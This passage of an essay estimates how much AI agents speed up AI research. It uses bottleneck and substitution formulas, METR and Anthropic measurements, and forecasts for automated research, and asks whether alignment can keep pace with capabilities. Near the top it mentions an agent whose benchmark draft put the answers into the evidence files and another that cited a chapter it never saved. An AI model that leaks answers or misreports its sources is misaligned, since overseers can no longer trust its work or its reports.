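A benchmark on which a model already scores 98 leaves agents almost no room to improve. Some of the agent's drafts had worse faults. One included the answers in the evidence files, and another cited a book chapter but had saved only a university's home page. On a third benchmark, about bugs that silently damage a training run, the researchers let the agent work alone for five rounds and then split its work into two branches. The branch that received expert advice produced the harder benchmark.

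The comparison with the undirected run is weak because there was only one such run and the agent also chose a different subject. The detailed instructions came with selected sources, so either could have caused the gain. Each benchmark had only ten tasks. The researchers expect the pattern to change as models improve.

A pivotal contribution can still be quick, and the bottleneck formula depends on how long each step takes. If an expert needs two days to write a detailed specification in a project of 100 working days, that step alone would still allow a 50-fold speed-up. But few people may be able to write a good specification, and every project would need some of their time.

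Agents can run many experiments side by side, but they can't observe six months of use in a week. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* makes a similar point about industry, arguing that perhaps no research team could double an assembly line's efficiency in five minutes. Alignment researchers can replace a long experiment with a short one on a small model if they have reason to believe the short one predicts the long one's outcome, but finding that out takes at least a few long experiments.

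AI can reduce the compute that experiments need by making their code faster. Anthropic regularly gives Claude a program that trains a small model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. A large training run probably has less room for improvement, since specialists have already tuned it. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since January 2025, but its supply of compute had also grown, so it is unclear how much agents contributed.

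Judging evidence may be the hardest part to speed up safely. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it, and it already has Claude review every proposed change. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website. Anthropic could calculate that share because engineers had already traced the failures to specific bugs. Nobody has a comparable list of known errors for alignment research, where an error may stay undetected until a model causes harm.

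### When the mix of work changes

The formula holds f fixed, as if researchers did the same work as before, only faster. In practice, they change what they do.

The formula overestimates the speed-up when agents produce more candidate results for people to judge, as they do in mass trials with an unreliable checker. If f = 0.9, s = 50 and the remaining 10% of the work is judging, the formula gives a speed-up of 8.5. If each useful result then requires three times as much judging as before, the project takes 0.018 + 0.3 of its original time, and the speed-up drops to 3.1.

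The formula is too pessimistic when people can replace slow work with fast work. A researcher who can run a hundred experiments cheaply needs to think less about which one to run. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero if every result needs fixed amounts of both kinds of work and grows as one kind can stand in for the other. In the version that Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applies to AI research, the speed-up is

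- S = [f × s^(σ−1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(σ−1)).

With σ = 0 this is the bottleneck formula again. As σ approaches 1, it becomes s^f.

| Substitution (σ) | f = 0.6, s = 50 | f = 0.9, s = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 19 |
| 1 | 10 | 34 |

Kwa argues that σ is well above zero for coding at Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and every result needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Then even instantaneous coding could at most double both the number of results and the amount of code. Since the amount of code grew eightfold, they must be using more of it per result.

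This could mean that code replaces other work, or that much of the new code is worth little. Kwa gives examples of the second kind from METR, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, which nobody would have drawn by hand. In a larger example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors in April 2026. An engineer estimated that this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years saved would be misleading, because no one would have spent that long on them.

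In alignment research, σ probably differs from task to task. Trying many training methods can make up for poor judgement about which to try. But if all the experiments rely on the same doubtful assumption, running more of them can't settle what an ambiguous result implies about a future model.

### Measured speed-ups

A randomised trial would be the cleanest way to measure a speed-up. METR ran one in early 2025 and found, as Kwa recalls, that AI made software developers about 20% slower, though they believed it made them about 20% faster. The trial has become difficult to repeat. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and this probably biased the estimated speed-up downwards. Time measurements are also unreliable when one person runs several agents at once.

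METR (2026) then did an exploratory analysis of 5,305 past coding sessions by seven of its staff. It had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The ratio of this estimate to the time people actually spent ranged from about 1.5 to 13. This covers only tasks for which the staff chose to use an agent, not the rest of their work.

Surveys are easy to run and can cover everything a person does. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) asked the company to publish the survey's wording and say how long people spent answering. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report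 and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence, because of the small sample, the framing and the difficulty people have with such questions. In its own survey in May, METR (2026) asked separately about increases in speed and in the value of what people produced, since someone can do tasks much faster but choose less valuable ones.

Kwa's calculation starts from the eightfold increase in code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and σ is 1, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result barely changes for other plausible values of σ, because a low σ would imply that AI made coding far more than eight times as fast, and a high σ that it made coding less than eight times as fast. Uncertainty about how much the extra code accomplishes matters more. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, a rough figure from METR's trial, the estimate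 falls to about 2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, assuming that AI helps only with code.

A researcher's output is still only one input to progress, since experiments also need compute. Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

- progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

A researcher who works 2.8 times as fast with the same compute then makes progress 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, the researcher would have to work 3.5 times as fast.

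METR tried to measure Anthropic's pace of progress directly. Its team spent 11 weeks with internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The public evidence rests largely on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

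Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction. In April 2026 it described the acceleration from AI as "well short of" a doubling. In the public version of an August report, it said the factor was not yet 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

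Estimates differ on how much of the doubling is due to AI. METR tentatively puts it at 80%, while Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below half. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test their additional ideas, and the extra compute then causes part of the acceleration. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. If AI accounts for half of the increase in pace, it made progress about 1.5 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times on METR's estimate.

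The answer also affects how much faster researchers must work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from the doubling. Part of the growth in capabilities comes from larger training runs, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because people find the easiest improvements first, Cotra guesses the figure today is about ten. Anthropic staff informally report twelve. If Tadepalli is right about compute, a much smaller speed-up would be enough.

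| Quantity | Method | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a small training program, April 2026 | Fixed test | 52 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, second quarter of 2026 | Count of lines | 8 |
| Output per Anthropic researcher, March 2026 | Poll of 130 people | 4 |
| Output per Anthropic researcher, second quarter of 2026 | Calculation from code | About 2.5 |
| Pace of capability gains at Anthropic, October 2026 | Benchmark index | About 2 |

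The factor gets smaller as the measurement gets closer to actual progress, as the bottleneck formula predicts. However, Anthropic's models improved between the first measurements and the last.

None of these figures is for alignment research alone. As a rough guide, if alignment researchers gain as much from AI as their colleagues, Greenblatt's formula also holds for their work, and their compute stays the same, then Kwa's 2.5 would make alignment research about 1.7 times as fast, and Cotra's 10 would make it about 3.5 times as fast. Both speedup estimates are too high if judging evidence takes up a larger share of alignment research than of capabilities research.

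### Will capabilities research gain more?

A small difference in f can make an alignment result arrive after the model that requires it. Suppose the result is 24 months away and the model is 36 months away, which leaves a year to spare. If agents work 50 times as fast on 60% of alignment research and 80% of capabilities research, alignment research goes 2.4 times as fast overall and capabilities research 4.6 times as fast. The result then arrives after 9.9 months and the model after 7.8, so the result is about two months late.

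There are good reasons to expect such a difference. A capabilities researcher can usually tell from a score whether a change helped, and developers can use the same scores to train the agents that do the research. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress sped up after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with hard-to-check answers. METR's doubling, too, is for well-defined tasks. OpenAI hopes that its automated researcher will also work on alignment, but says it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

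AI could instead speed up alignment research more than capabilities research on alignment problems where progress can be scored. Anthropic's agents needed about six hours on average to beat the best human idea for reducing a known fault. Chen and colleagues argue that human researchers' time is still the bottleneck for such work, whereas OpenAI names compute as a limit on its research overall. If this difference holds, extra labour helps alignment research more. Suppose the exponent on labour is 0.8 for alignment research and 0.55 for capabilities research. A tenfold increase in labour would then make alignment research 6.3 times as fast and capabilities research 3.5 times as fast. The 0.8 is an invented figure, and it would be too high for questions that depend on long experiments or human judgement.

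Alignment may also have more easy gains left than capabilities research. Cotra notes that faster progress in capabilities uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so researchers need ever more labour to maintain the pace. Far fewer people have worked on alignment, and agents may be the first to seriously attempt some of its problems, as they probably were for many of the OEIS conjectures.

Relative progress also depends on where companies send their compute. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the compute assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. The restriction therefore did little to slow the research as a whole. A company that can reassign compute this quickly could just as well give it to alignment.

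Slowing capabilities research also raises the ratio. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September. Tadepalli's analysis supports rules that limit compute for research. Halving that compute would slow progress by 27%, according to Greenblatt's formula. Theoretical alignment work needs little compute and could continue at nearly full speed, but the limits would hinder large alignment experiments unless the rules exempted them.

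### Forecasts and how they turned out

OpenAI set the best-known targets in autumn 2025. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI systems to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. In September 2026, the company announced that it had met the first target, though Fortune (2026) notes that it used its own metrics. Its agents often needed help with tasks of four to eight hours, but this doesn't rule out meeting the target, since interns also need help and the definition includes human direction. The 2028 system is supposed to set its own research questions. That is a much larger step, since high-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August.

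| Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| AI speeds up AI research 1.15 to 1.3 times (Greenblatt) | 2026 | Probably too low |
| AI can do tasks that take a person days (Anthropic) | 2026 | Met for some research tasks at OpenAI |
| AI can do tasks that take a person weeks (Anthropic) | 2027 | Not yet due |
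| Claude leads Anthropic's internal research (Benjamin Todd) | Mid-2027 | Not yet due |
| Nearly full automation of that research (Todd) | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | March 2028 | Not yet due |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, collects Greenblatt's and Todd's forecasts and judges that events are several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought too fast. Greenblatt's error is smaller if Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, and his forecast would match the low end of METR's range. Still, the forecasts whose dates have passed were about right or too cautious.

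Todd's dates come from extending a trend in Anthropic's data, and Anthropic's own two dates depend on a trend continuing. Anthropic thinks its curves could flatten, for example if more compute and data cannot produce good research judgement, but it considers this unlikely. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

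These forecasts are all about AI research in general, and no comparable forecast gives a date for a particular alignment result. The forecast dates still limit which experiments can be useful. If an alignment question needs two eight-month experiments in sequence, and the first began in December 2026, the answer would arrive in April 2028, a month after OpenAI's target for an automated researcher.
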